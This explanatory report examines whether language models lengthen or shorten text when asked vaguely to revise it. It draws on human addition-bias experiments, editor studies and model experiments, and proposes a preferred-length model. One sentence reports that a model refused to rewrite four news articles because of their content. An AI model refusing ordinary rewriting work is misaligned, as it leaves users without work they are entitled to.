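# Directional biases in how language models revise text under vague feedback

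## What a vague request to revise leaves open

A user may ask a language model to revise a paragraph with only a vague comment, such as "make this better". The comment doesn't specify whether the paragraph should become shorter, longer or just different, so the model has to guess. The model has a directional bias if its revisions of many texts consistently lean, on average, toward one kind of change that nobody asked for, such as shortening. The bias can also involve vocabulary, tone or how firmly the text states its claims.

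People often ask language models to revise text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examined a representative sample of conversations and classified 28.1% of messages as writing. The largest group of these were requests to edit or critique text that the user had supplied, which made up 10.6% of all messages and more than a third of writing messages. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University article, reports that two-thirds of writing messages modify the user's text, but that figure includes translation and the writing of summaries and arguments, so the narrower count is the better guide to revision in the ordinary sense.

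Those counts stop in mid-2025. Writing was still among the leading uses in the second quarter of 2026, when ChatGPT had more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) shows that in September 2026 writing was also more common in work messages than in other messages.

It is harder to say how many of these requests are vague, but *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) offers some small-scale evidence. Proofreading was the students' most common request about text they already had. Seven participants (9.1%) gave ChatGPT a direction by asking it to shorten a passage or remove some of it. Others wanted better overall quality, which doesn't specify how the text should change.

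### The revision loop

Revision means producing a new version of an existing text. A reviser, human or machine, reads a draft and someone's comments on it and then writes a new draft, which can be revised again in the same way. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022) formalizes this as a series of rounds, in which round *t* turns the text D(*t*−1) into D(*t*), that continues until the text meets a stopping criterion. In that paper, revision stopped after ten rounds or when a round changed nothing.

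Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the first in 109 real conversations. More than half of those turns gave feedback on the model's previous reply, and little of it was praise. One of their categories covers messages in which the user tells the model it got something wrong but not how to fix it.

The model has the draft and the comment, but not the commenter's idea of what the finished text should look like. It can reply with a question, but if it returns a new draft instead, it has chosen how to change the text without that information.

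### Four things a comment can leave out

Feedback is vague when it leaves open what is wrong with the text, where the problem is, in what direction to change the text, or how much to change it.

Research on teaching has a similar scheme. Nelson and Schunn (2008), in *The nature of feedback*, a study of students' comments on each other's writing, treat specificity as a continuum from a bare verdict of right or wrong to a comment that identifies the problem, locates it and offers a solution. This report also separates a solution's direction from its size, because "trim the opening" gives only a direction, while "lose about sixty words from the opening" gives both. One of Nelson and Schunn's examples of a global comment, "All of your arguments need more support", clearly identifies the fault and implies a direction (add something), but leaves the writer to work out where and how much to add.

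The same is true of the requests people type to a chatbot. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) derived five types of revision request from watching people write essays with a model's help. "Expansion" specifies the direction of the change. "Minimal edits" roughly specifies its size, and "grammar" specifies the kind of fault to correct. "Completion" specifies both a place, the unfinished end, and a direction. The fifth type, a general request to improve the essay, doesn't specify a direction, size, kind of fault or place.

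Vaguer feedback led to fewer successful repairs in both of the models described here, and the drop was larger for the weaker one. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted a single fault, such as a swapped cause and effect, in each of a set of good answers and had models repair them under three grades of feedback. Google's Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the faults when told how to fix them, 92.8% when told only what the problem was, and 89.7% when told only that a problem existed. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were about 81%, 66% and 60%. Every planted fault had a correct repair, but a paragraph of ordinary prose that "isn't quite working" usually has several possible repairs, and the interesting question is which one the model picks.

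The draft and the conversation around it only partly reveal what the user wants. In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) took real conversations in which a user had asked a chatbot to change something it had just produced, hid the request, and had models predict it. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, matched the real request 28% of the time with its first guess and 47% of the time within five guesses. When the request introduced information that appeared nowhere in the conversation, the five-guess figure dropped to 18%. A fixed list of five generic requests, including both "Make it shorter and more concise" and "Add more detail and examples", matched 11% of cases. Much of the material was code, and predicting a hidden request is harder than interpreting a vague one, but a strong model would still have done far better if context alone determined what users want.

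### Edit operations

*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on revision, defines an edit as one coherent change to a document. A revision is what an editor saves, and may contain many edits. The usual list of edit operations goes back to a 1981 study by Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte. *Sentence-level Rewriting Detection* (Zhang and Litman, 2014) lists Faigley and Witte's six operations as addition, deletion, substitution, permutation, distribution and consolidation.

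| Operation | Before | After | Change in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | The library closes on Sundays. | The library closes on Sundays, when most families are free. | +5 |
| Deleting | The library is, in many ways, a public room. | The library is a public room. | −3 |
| Substituting | Visitors utilise the desks. | Visitors use the desks. | 0 |
| Reordering | On Sundays the desks stand empty. | The desks stand empty on Sundays. | 0 |
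| Merging | The roof leaks. The books get damp. | The roof leaks and the books get damp. | +1 |
| Splitting | The roof leaks, so the books get damp. | The roof leaks. The books get damp. | −1 |

Counting additions, deletions and modifications is not straightforward, because the label depends on the unit of text. *Re3* (2024) points out that lengthening a sentence counts as an addition at the phrase level but a modification at the sentence level. Merging two sentences causes a similar problem. Zhang and Litman's software first records a merger as one modified sentence and one deleted sentence, then joins the two records in a later step. A program without that later step would report a deletion even though the text had lost nothing.

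An editor may also perform the same operation for different motives, such as deleting a sentence because it repeats an earlier one or because it is false. Lan and colleagues call the motive the edit intention and keep it separate from the action.

### One paragraph, three revisions

Suppose the manager of a town library has written a 200-word paragraph for a funding application. She describes the history of the building in the first 60 words and how crowded the reading room gets on Saturdays in the next 100, and she asks for money to open on Sundays only in the last 40. A colleague reads it and comments, "This isn't quite working."

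One reviser decides that the history is padding and deletes it, cutting the paragraph from 200 words to 140. Another thinks the request comes too late, so moves it to the front and replaces 50 words of stiff phrasing with 50 plainer ones, which keeps the length at 200. A third thinks the case is thin because any funder will wonder about wages, and adds 60 words on staffing costs from the application's own budget, bringing the total to 260. All three could defend their choice to the colleague, who may well have had none of these changes in mind.

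The length ratio measures the difference as the word count after revision divided by the word count before. Its natural logarithm is zero when the length stays the same.

| Words after revision | Length ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.70 | −0.357 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 260 | 1.30 | +0.262 |

The logarithm is used because equal and opposite changes don't cancel when plain ratios are averaged. If a model halves one text and doubles another, the length ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their mean of 1.25 would look like a tendency to expand. The logarithms are −0.693 and +0.693, which average to zero. The table has a milder form of the same asymmetry. On the log scale, cutting 60 words from a 200-word text is a larger proportional change than adding 60, and an expansion that offset the cut to 140 words would have to reach about 286 words.

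Length also shows only the net change. If a reviser adds *a* words to a draft of *w* words and deletes *d*, the length ratio is 1 + (*a* − *d*)/*w*. The 200-word version has a ratio of exactly 1, the same as an unrevised paragraph, although its reviser replaced a quarter of the words and moved the main point.

If a language model produced the 140-word version, that one revision wouldn't show whether the model has a habit of cutting or correctly noticed that nobody needed the history. Telling these apart requires many texts. Suppose the model revises a hundred different paragraphs, each with the same comment, and the logarithm of the length ratio averages −0.15, meaning that a typical paragraph lost about 14% of its words. If the individual values have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error of the average is 0.30 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.03. The average is then five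 standard errors below zero, too far to attribute to chance.

Cutting the drafts could still be good editing, since all hundred paragraphs may have been padded, in which case a careful human would have cut them too. One test is to compare the model's revisions with those a person made of the same drafts. If people also average −0.15, the drafts probably needed cutting, but if people average +0.05, the model is biased toward cutting. An average near zero doesn't rule out a bias, because a model that pulls every text toward a preferred length could lengthen the short ones and shorten the long ones by amounts that cancel out.

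### Directional bias, over-editing and error

Over-editing means changing more of a text than the request calls for, in any direction. A model that rewrites every sentence when the user wanted the typos fixed has over-edited, even if the word count stays the same. A model could also have a directional bias without over-editing. If it cut a tenth of every paragraph when asked to "make this better", no single user would have grounds for complaint, and the bias would be visible only in the average change in length.

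Over-editing is easiest to identify when the request sets a limit. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), a study of how well models change a chosen quality of a text, includes an unusually strict prompt that tells the model to change nothing else, "even if it makes the rewritten text sound unnatural". Any further change is then clearly excessive. A general request for improvement sets no such limit, so whether a full rewrite goes too far is a matter of judgement. This is one reason to study the direction of edits under vague feedback, since the average direction can be informative even if nobody agrees on how much editing was appropriate.

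Plain error is a separate category, and a single instance is enough to show it. If the revised paragraph says the library is asking to close on Sundays, the reviser has got a fact wrong. Errors can also have a direction. A model that regularly dropped the word "not" would be making mistakes as well as shortening texts, though hardly by enough to notice.

### Where a lean could come from

A chatbot's habits come from several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns what many kinds of prose look like by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests paired with suitable replies, some of which may be edits. Preference training moves it toward outputs that people or other models rated higher. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), raters compare pairs of outputs, a second model called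 a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the chatbot is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A directional bias in revision could arise at any of these stages. Preference training is the most obvious candidate because it rewards whatever raters like, but raters are known to have a length bias, a tendency to favour the longer of two equally good outputs, which on its face should make revisions longer.

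## How people revise, and what they do when a comment is vague

A person's revision of the same draft is the natural comparison for a model's, but people also have biases when they revise, and in most experiments on the subject they add material.

### Adding comes to mind first

In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021) tested whether people are as ready to remove parts as to add them when improving something. According to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, 1,585 participants worked on eight puzzles and problems that allowed either approach. One task was to make a grid pattern symmetrical by shading or erasing squares. Of the 94 people who completed it, 73 added squares, 18 removed squares and three ended with the same number they started with.

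Energion's *Wordy Revisions* (2021), an editor's blog post quoting Ars Technica's account of the study, reports results for two less abstract tasks. Only 28% of participants improved a travel itinerary by dropping destinations. When participants improved essays, the word count went up in all but 17% of cases.

The writing task is the one closest to editing a paragraph. *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) modelled a test of language models on it, asking for an edit of a summary "with the goal of improving how well you summarized the text". One version of the prompt presented the summary as the model's own and another as somebody else's. A summary leaves out most of its source by design, so restoring a missing point is an obvious way to improve it. A padded cover letter has no such omissions, so the 17% figure may overstate how often people lengthen ordinary prose.

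Participants might have considered removing something and decided against it, so a count of additions also doesn't show that they overlooked anything. Adams and colleagues used a Lego structure to distinguish overlooking a removal from rejecting it. A flat roof rested on a single block at one corner of a pillar, and 197 passers-by on a university quad could earn a dollar by making the roof stable, less ten cents for each piece they added. The cheapest solution was to remove the block, so that the roof sat flat on the pillar. Of the 98 people who heard only about the cost of adding pieces, 40 (41%) removed the block. The other 99 also heard that removing pieces was free, and 60 of them (61%) removed it.

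That reminder contained no new information. In UVA Today's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, an interview with three of the researchers, Adams says that when the team quizzed participants, both groups already knew that removal was free. If people had weighed removal and rejected it, the reminder should have made no difference. It raised the removal rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 33 points. Oversight is only part of the explanation, because 39 of the 99 people who heard the reminder didn't remove the block.

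Conversable Economist's *are subtractions underrated* (2021) describes a similar result for a drawing of a miniature golf hole. Participants told they could add or remove features were much more likely to suggest removing some. After three practice runs, more people found the better, subtractive solution to a version of the grid puzzle. People given a distracting second task found such solutions less often. The only good exceptions the team found to the tendency to add involved something glaringly out of place, such as liver in a grilled cheese sandwich.

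If the same holds for prose, a vague comment should lead people to make a text longer when they revise it. Unlike "tighten this", "make this better" doesn't remind them that they can cut. They may also keep a sentence that is merely unnecessary, even though they would cut an absurd one.

Adams and colleagues can only speculate about where the habit comes from. In the UVA Today interview, Adams suggests that additions are easier to show off as one's own contribution and may earn more praise, and that people tend to conflate "more", "higher" and "better".

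### How far the habit generalizes

Fillon, Souchet and Girandola (2022), in *People overlook subtractive change*, repeated at least one of the original experiments. FORRT's replication database entry, *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, lists the replication as successful, with 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones.

The two teams got different results on whether the goal of improvement matters. Adams and colleagues found that people subtracted about as often when trying to make a thing worse as when trying to make it better, while participants in the replication offered fewer subtractive ideas when the goal was improvement. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) point out this difference in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, and they ran their own comparison of positive and neutral instructions, using a grid puzzle and a summary to edit.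 Across two studies with 588 and 751 human participants, people added more than they subtracted, though less so when subtraction was quicker. On the summary, a positive instruction led people to add more than a neutral one did, but only in the second study. The researchers discarded any summary that ended at its original word count, so the summary results show whether people who changed the length added or subtracted, but not how often people kept the length the same.

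Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, found a more mixed result among 58 adults in Sweden and the United States and 58 Swedish children aged nine or ten. On grids whose patterns favoured neither adding nor removing, the adults did both about equally. On a Lego task, the adults leaned towards adding only when the researchers grouped solutions that combined adding and removing with the purely additive ones. Americans produced most of those, and Swedes produced most of the purely subtractive solutions. On the grids, the children added more than the adults did.

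However, Juvrud and colleagues told everyone that they could add or take away, and asked them to use as few bricks or moves as possible. In the original experiments, cues like these made people subtract more. The weaker result is therefore good evidence that the habit of adding varies with the task and the population, but we can infer little from it about people who receive no cue, such as someone revising from a vague comment.

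### Detecting a fault and diagnosing it

The participants in these experiments had a goal, but no reader had told them that something was wrong. *Detection, Diagnosis, and the Strategies of Revision* (Flower, Hayes and colleagues, 1986) is an influential account of how a writer gets from dissatisfaction with a passage to a change in it. It separates detection, noticing that something is wrong, from diagnosis, identifying the problem well enough to suggest a remedy. "This sounds off" is a detection, while "The 'he' in the second sentence could mean either brother" is a diagnosis, and a writer who has made it knows more or less what to do.

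A writer who has detected a problem but can't diagnose it may ignore it, put it off or look for more information. The writer may also rewrite the passage, keeping its gist but not its wording. Rewriting doesn't require the writer to know what was wrong. It may remove the fault, but it may also remove good sentences. Repair requires a diagnosis, and it usually changes less because the writer knows which words to leave alone.

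A writer who gets a vague comment learns that a reader has detected a problem, but still has to diagnose it. If the library manager can't work out why her colleague thinks the funding paragraph "isn't quite working", she may rewrite it all from memory and end up with 200 mostly different words. If she realizes that the request for money comes too late, she only needs to move two sentences to the top.

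On this account, vague feedback should lead people to change more of the text without consistently making it shorter or longer, because someone who retells a passage from its gist will forget some details and think of new ones. The addition experiments suggest something different, but both could be right, since this account concerns how much of the text people change and the experiments concern which changes they think of. The distinction between detection and diagnosis also fits the planted-fault experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, in which models repaired fewer faults when told only that there was a problem than when told what it was.

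Skilled editors who agree on where a problem lies often disagree about what it is. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit paragraphs produced by language models and label the problem behind each edit. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the passages they chose to change was 0.57. It dropped to 0.23 when overlaps counted only if the writers gave the same reason for the change.

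One of the shared paragraphs contained the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". All three writers objected to it.

| Writer | Diagnosis | What replaced the phrase | Change in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cliché | "The numbers stared back" | −6 |
| B | Cliché | "the numbers", then "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height" | +3 |
| C | Unnecessary exposition | Nothing | −10 |

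Writers A and B agreed on what was wrong with the phrase, but one shortened it and the other lengthened it. If professionals differ this much over ten words that they all dislike, a single human revision of a draft is a weak standard for judging a model's revision. A useful baseline needs many drafts or several revisers for each draft.

### Students reword and experienced writers restructure

Diagnosing problems in a draft takes skill, so experience should change how people revise. *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers* (Sommers, 1980) compared 20 first-year university students with 20 experienced adult writers, including journalists and editors. Each participant wrote three essays and rewrote each one twice.

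The students mostly treated revision as a search for better words. They swapped and deleted words, often because they had noticed a repetition, but seldom added or moved material. The experienced writers were trying to find the shape of an argument. They made most of their changes at the sentence level, mainly by adding and deleting, but they used every kind of operation at every level. They also had what Sommers calls "a concern for their readership" (quoted by Chakrabarty and colleagues).

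Faigley and Witte (1981) reached a compatible result in *Analyzing Revision*. They compared inexperienced students, advanced students and expert adults, six each, and found that a larger share of the experts' changes than of the students' altered the meaning of the text. They counted corrections and paraphrases as changes that leave the meaning intact. Among the changes in meaning, they separated details from changes important enough to affect a summary of the text. Their list of edit operations is still in use.

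These small studies of people revising their own drafts establish that "what a person would have done" depends heavily on the person. They don't establish whether experts shorten or lengthen texts. A model that polishes vocabulary and leaves the argument alone is revising much like Sommers's students. If it deletes one sentence and writes another, it is closer to the experienced writers, but it might look reckless to a researcher whose baseline came from a first-year composition class.

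### Cutting a colleague's sentences

People are more careful with text that belongs to someone else. *Tracking Changes in Collaborative Writing* (Birnholtz and Ibara, 2012), a qualitative study of groups that write together, found that co-authors worry about how their edits will look to the others and take steps to avoid giving offence. The paper uses the term "group maintenance" for keeping relationships in good order while writing together.

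Deletion is the edit most likely to cause trouble between co-authors. Adding a sentence leaves a co-author's work intact, but deleting one implies that it wasn't worth keeping, and if tracked changes are on, the co-author will see the line struck out with the editor's name attached. A marginal comment such as "do we need this?" is safer because it lets the sentence's author decide.

Hal Arkes, a judgement researcher who was not involved in the Lego experiments, told Science News about a similar asymmetry in organizations. He said that leaders make friends when they add staff and money, while cuts have "serious downsides".

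An editor may see that a paragraph should be cut and still leave it in out of tact. A researcher who compares successive drafts of a co-written document will undercount the cuts that editors thought were needed, because some appear only as comments in the margin. These comments are often vague on purpose. For example, "I wonder about this section" is polite largely because it doesn't specify a change.

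Co-authored documents are a doubtful baseline for a model's revisions because they show how people edit each other's text when politeness matters. A user who asks a chatbot to improve a draft has invited changes and has no working relationship with the chatbot to protect.

### Editing a machine's draft

Tact matters less when a machine wrote the draft, and in both large collections described here, people cut more than they added.

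*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1,349 comments that a language model drafted for students on a teaching platform. A teacher first marked a student's short answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The model then drafted a comment, which the teacher could send unchanged, edit or replace. The 117 teachers sent 77.8% of the comments unchanged.

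The comments that teachers edited shrank from an average of 48.4 words to 41.0, a ratio of 0.85, or −0.17 on the log scale. When the comments they left unchanged are included, the average fell only from 43.2 words to 41.6, a ratio of 0.96. The first ratio is the fairer comparison for a chatbot, because a chatbot that has just been asked to revise has no comparable habit of returning the text unchanged.

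The comments that teachers edited were originally longer than the ones they left alone. After editing, they averaged 41.0 words, close to the 41.9-word average of the unedited comments. Teachers may prefer a length of about 40 words for this kind of comment and edit mainly when a draft is longer. Two averages can't establish this, but they do give a reason not to assume that the 15% cut in this setting would also apply to shorter comments.

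Borchers and colleagues also sorted the distinct comments into types, including "high-information" comments, which explain or advise, and "corrective" ones, which do little more than indicate whether the answer is right. Among the comments that teachers edited, the high-information share fell from 59.9% to 48.0%. The shift was small, and some of it came from knowledge or opinions that the model didn't have. One teacher replaced the model's congratulations with a remark that the answer was generic and incomplete. Another added a warning about plagiarism, and a third changed a comment from English into Brazilian Portuguese.

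A few teachers may also have strongly influenced the averages. Only 60 of the 117 teachers edited any comments. Half of the teachers edited fewer than 6% of their comments, while the most active tenth edited about two-thirds or more. A busy teacher may send a wordy comment because fixing it would take too long, so teachers didn't necessarily approve of the comments they left unedited.

Chakrabarty and colleagues built the second collection, LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished). It contains 8,035 edits that 18 writers made to 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the paragraphs are literary fiction, and they average 205 words. The researchers urged the writers to improve the text as they saw fit and set no limit on the number of edits, so LAMP is a large record of how skilled people respond to a request that gives no direction.

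People mostly reworded. Replacements made up 74% of the edits, deletions 18% and insertions 8%. An edit counted as a deletion only if it removed at least 40 characters, perhaps seven words, and added none, and as an insertion only if it added at least 40 characters and removed none. One writer's suggestion to change "seemed to amplify" to "amplified" would therefore have counted as a replacement, even though it would have cut two words. It is hard to infer the net change in length from these shares, because replacements could have made the text longer or shorter.

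The writers attributed 28% of their edits to awkward wording, 20% to poor sentence structure, 18% to unnecessary exposition and 17% to cliché. Fewer edits addressed a lack of specific detail, which typically takes more words to fix. In one paragraph, a writer shortened the description of an expressway that "loomed above, a concrete behemoth" and darkened a desolate landscape, saying only that it cast a long shadow. In another, a writer replaced a stock opening about a doctor's fall from grace with a longer passage about the patients who came to him in pain.

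The writers had to choose from a list of seven faults, which might have nudged them toward certain edits. But the researchers had based that list on an earlier exercise in which eight writers described problems in their own words. Their labels included "fluff" and "slim down", so writers were complaining about padding before the list existed.

The writers made an average of 10.2 edits to paragraphs they rated 2 out of 10, and 2.4 to paragraphs they rated 10. Corrections to wording and clichés became rarer as quality rose, but edits to unnecessary exposition stayed roughly constant. Perhaps the models padded their good paragraphs as much as their bad ones, or perhaps trained writers trim whatever they are given. LAMP contains only edits to machine prose, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to have the same writers edit a mix of human and machine paragraphs without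 telling them which were which.

### What "unbiased" can mean

An average change of zero is a poor definition of "unbiased", because a good editor shortens padded drafts. Agreement with people is a better standard, but people are biased too. In the Lego experiment, 41% of participants removed the block without a reminder and 61% did so with one, on the same campus and the same task. A model that matched the lower figure would behave as people do, but it would also miss the option they miss. The higher figure is closer to what people choose when they have both options in mind, which is usually what someone wants from an editor. For prose, that means comparing a model with people who know that they may cut, add or leave the text alone.

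The comparison also has to account for whose text people are revising. In an invented example, a model's revisions of a set of drafts average −0.10 on the log scale, the authors' own revisions average +0.05, and revisions by professional editors who have never met the authors average −0.15. The model then leans toward cutting by 0.15 relative to the authors, and toward keeping text by 0.05 relative to the editors. The evidence above makes a gap of this kind plausible. People expanded their summaries in the addition experiments and shortened a machine's comments to students, and they hesitate to delete a colleague's sentences.

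A model revising a user's draft is in roughly the position of an outside editor whom the author has asked for help, so the best human comparison is an editor given the same draft, the same vague comment and permission to cut. Authors' revisions of their own essays, such as those in the ArgRewrite corpus, are easier to collect, but comparing a model with them tests whether it revises a text as its author would have, which is a slightly different question. That question may matter more to someone who wants to keep their own voice. In the LAMP study, expert readers largely preferred the versions that other experts had edited. This is a reason to take professional editors seriously as a standard of quality, at least for machine-written fiction, but it isn't evidence that someone who wrote a wedding speech would want the same treatment.

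## Whether revised text gets shorter or longer

Language models can shorten or lengthen text when they revise it. Older models differed from one another on the same task, and one shortened long student essays by a quarter but lengthened very short texts by 40%. A 2026 model told to omit nothing of substance when rewriting news articles shortened them by less than 3% on average.

### Early models and a single summary

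Adams and colleagues found that people usually lengthen a summary when they try to improve it, so a model with the same habit should lengthen it too. In 2024, Santagata and De Nobili had three models summarize the introduction to Wikipedia's article on the Roman Empire 1,000 times each. The models then edited these summaries, which the prompt labelled either as their own or as someone else's. The table gives the share of edited summaries that became shorter, and the rest became longer.

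| Model | Labelled as its own | Labelled as someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98.4% | 61.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.2% | 60.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.6% | 24.9% |

Only Mistral showed the same tendency as people, lengthening 59.4% of the summaries labelled as its own and 75.1% of those labelled as someone else's. The label had little effect on Claude's revisions but a large effect on GPT-3.5's. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, mention earlier research in which models changed machine-written text less than human-written text, but that can't explain GPT-3.5's result, because all the summaries were machine-written, whichever label they carried.

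These percentages show only how often a summary shrank, so one that lost a single word counts the same as one that lost half its length. Each model also revised its own summaries. If GPT-3.5 wrote longer first drafts than Mistral, it had more to cut, and the two models might have behaved more alike on identical drafts.

A bigger problem is that all the summaries came from one passage. A statistical test on 1,000 samples can rule out chance for summaries of the Roman Empire, but we would learn very little about cover letters or lab reports from 1,000 more of these summaries.

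The same study included several puzzles, which the models usually solved by adding something. One puzzle was to turn the string "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing a single letter. Both "abba" and "bb" are correct, but Claude added a letter every time and GPT-3.5 did so in 99.5% of its valid answers. Another was to make a five-brick Lego tower and a four-brick one the same height. Claude always added a brick, and GPT-3.5 did so in 76% of its valid answers, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98% of the time.

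GPT-3.5 and Claude added letters and bricks in puzzles but usually shortened prose. A model's preference for adding in puzzles is therefore a poor guide to how it edits text. All of these models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Long arguments shrink and short ones grow

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) used a much wider range of texts, having several models improve arguments that ran from about four sentences to more than thirty. The shortest came from Microtexts, a collection in English and German. The researchers also used 402 medium-length student essays and 86 longer ones from ArgRewrite, which contains three successive drafts of each essay. The prompt gave the topic, told the model to improve the argument and included three examples of human revisions, but didn't mention length.

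The most detailed results are for Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, Nvidia's version of a Meta model.

| Texts | Average characters before | Average characters after | Change | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microtexts | 472 | 662 | +40.2% | +0.338 |
| Student essays | 1,920 | 1,830 | −4.7% | −0.048 |
| ArgRewrite, first drafts | 3,128 | 2,348 | −25.0% | −0.287 |
| ArgRewrite, second drafts | 3,464 | 2,512 | −27.5% | −0.321 |
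| ArgRewrite, third drafts | 4,075 | 2,551 | −37.4% | −0.468 |

The model cut more from longer texts. The third ArgRewrite drafts were almost a thousand characters longer than the first drafts, but only about 200 characters longer after the model revised both. The model also used longer words, so word counts may have changed by somewhat different amounts.

ArgRewrite also allows a comparison with human revision, because the students revised the same drafts. Their second drafts were on average 11% longer than their first, and their third drafts were 18% longer than their second. The model made the first drafts 25% shorter and the second drafts 27% shorter. The difference between the students' and the model's changes in log length was 0.39 for the first drafts and 0.48 for the second.

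The comparison isn't quite fair, because the students had expert feedback when they wrote their second drafts and the model had none. The students were also revising their own essays, and an outside editor might well have cut more. So although the model didn't revise as the students did, it may not have cut too much. The two researchers compared 20 pairs of texts from each collection without knowing which version was the model's, and on average they preferred the model's version 79% of the time. They agreed with each other on only about 66% of the texts, so their preference is fairly weak evidence that the model's cuts weren't excessive.

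Most of the shortening happened where the model combined sentences. Huber and Niklaus used software to match each original sentence with its counterpart in the revision. They counted a merger when several original sentences matched one new sentence, and a deletion when an original sentence matched nothing. In the first ArgRewrite drafts, the model made 5.5 mergers and 0.3 deletions per essay. In the five groups of texts, mergers were 10 to 18 times as common as deletions. Mergers also became more frequent as texts got longer. The correlation with length across the models was 0.64 for mergers, 0.27 for deletions and near zero for added sentences.

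Merging sentences saves few words and can even add one. The essays shrank by a quarter, so the model must have dropped words or whole ideas while combining sentences. The essays may therefore have lost content even where few deletions were counted. A classifier found about five fewer premises in each revised essay than in its first draft, but it labels whole sentences, so it would record the same loss whether the model dropped a reason or put two reasons into one sentence.

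The short texts also changed mostly within sentences. The model added only about one new sentence for every 20 Microtexts, while the average number of words per sentence rose by 30%. Huber and Niklaus think the extra words were an attempt to add detail.

### News articles with nothing left out

Cuts of 25% or more might only mean that a model treats "improve this" as permission to leave things out. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) instead told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 news articles, ten by each of 50 authors, in its own words, without adding outside information or omitting anything of substance.

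The model refused to rewrite four articles because of their content. The other 496 went from an average of 511.2 words to 496.4, and the average change per article was −2.66%. The changes had a standard deviation of 4.49 percentage points, which gives a standard error of 0.20, so the average is about 13 standard errors below zero. The tendency to shorten is therefore reliable but very small, at about 15 words per article. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, more than a quarter of the articles got longer.

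This study shows that a recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra, can reword a whole article and leave its length almost unchanged. Rewriting therefore doesn't necessarily shorten text as much as it did in the CLEAR experiment, although the two studies differ in model and type of text as well as in the prompt. Because the prompt here was specific, the study doesn't show what GPT-5.6 Terra would do with "make this better".

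Older models changed the length of text more, even when the aim was to preserve its meaning. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied search systems using passages that Meta's Llama 2 had rewritten to say the same thing. On average, the rewritten passages were 2% to 20% shorter in 11 of the 12 collections whose lengths they list. In the other, a collection of encyclopedia passages averaging 53 words, they were 2% longer.

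### Rewriting a model's own reasoning

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer a question. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement*, had models rewrite this reasoning under a neutral prompt, without asking them to shorten it. The prompt described a skilled editor who should improve the passage's overall quality, making it more organized, coherent and accurate while keeping its core ideas.

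Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still cut heavily. Its median rewrite was about half as long as the original (a log length ratio of −0.69), though about 10% of its rewrites were longer. The distribution of length ratios had two peaks, so the model wasn't cutting every text by the same proportion.

This reasoning is unusually easy to shorten. A reasoning model often checks the same step several times, and Yao and colleagues only rewrote reasoning for problems the model already answered correctly every time. A stronger model scored samples of the reasoning out of 100, where higher scores mean less redundancy, and the score rose from 68 before rewriting to 82 after. A human editor might have cut just as much. The length ratios also come from the first 20 steps of a training run that rewarded the model for its rewrites, so training may already have affected them.

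The same paper reports that the reasoning Qwen3-8B wrote from scratch was 46% shorter after training than before. This is a different measurement because it reflects the model learning to write more briefly from the start, not shortening a text by revising it.

### The preferred-length hypothesis

One explanation for these mixed results is that a model has a preferred length and moves each text part of the way toward it. In symbols,

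ln(L′/L) = −b ln(L/L∗)

where L is the length before revision, L′ is the length after it, L∗ is the preferred length and b is the strength of the pull. If b is 0, revision doesn't change the length of any text. If b is 1, every text ends up at exactly L∗.

Suppose b is 0.2 and L∗ is 300 words. For a 100-word text, L/L∗ is one third, and its logarithm is −1.099. Multiplying by −0.2 gives +0.220, so the text grows by a factor of about 1.25.

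| Words before | Words after | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | +0.220 |
| 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 900 | 722 | −0.220 |

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher who tested only 900-word reports would conclude that the model shortens text, and one who tested only 100-word emails would conclude that it lengthens text.

The CLEAR results fit this pattern well. A straight line through the five rows of that table, on log scales, gives a b of about 0.35 and crosses zero at about 1,340 characters, or a little over 200 words. Both values are rough because they come from five averages, three of which are from drafts of the same essays.

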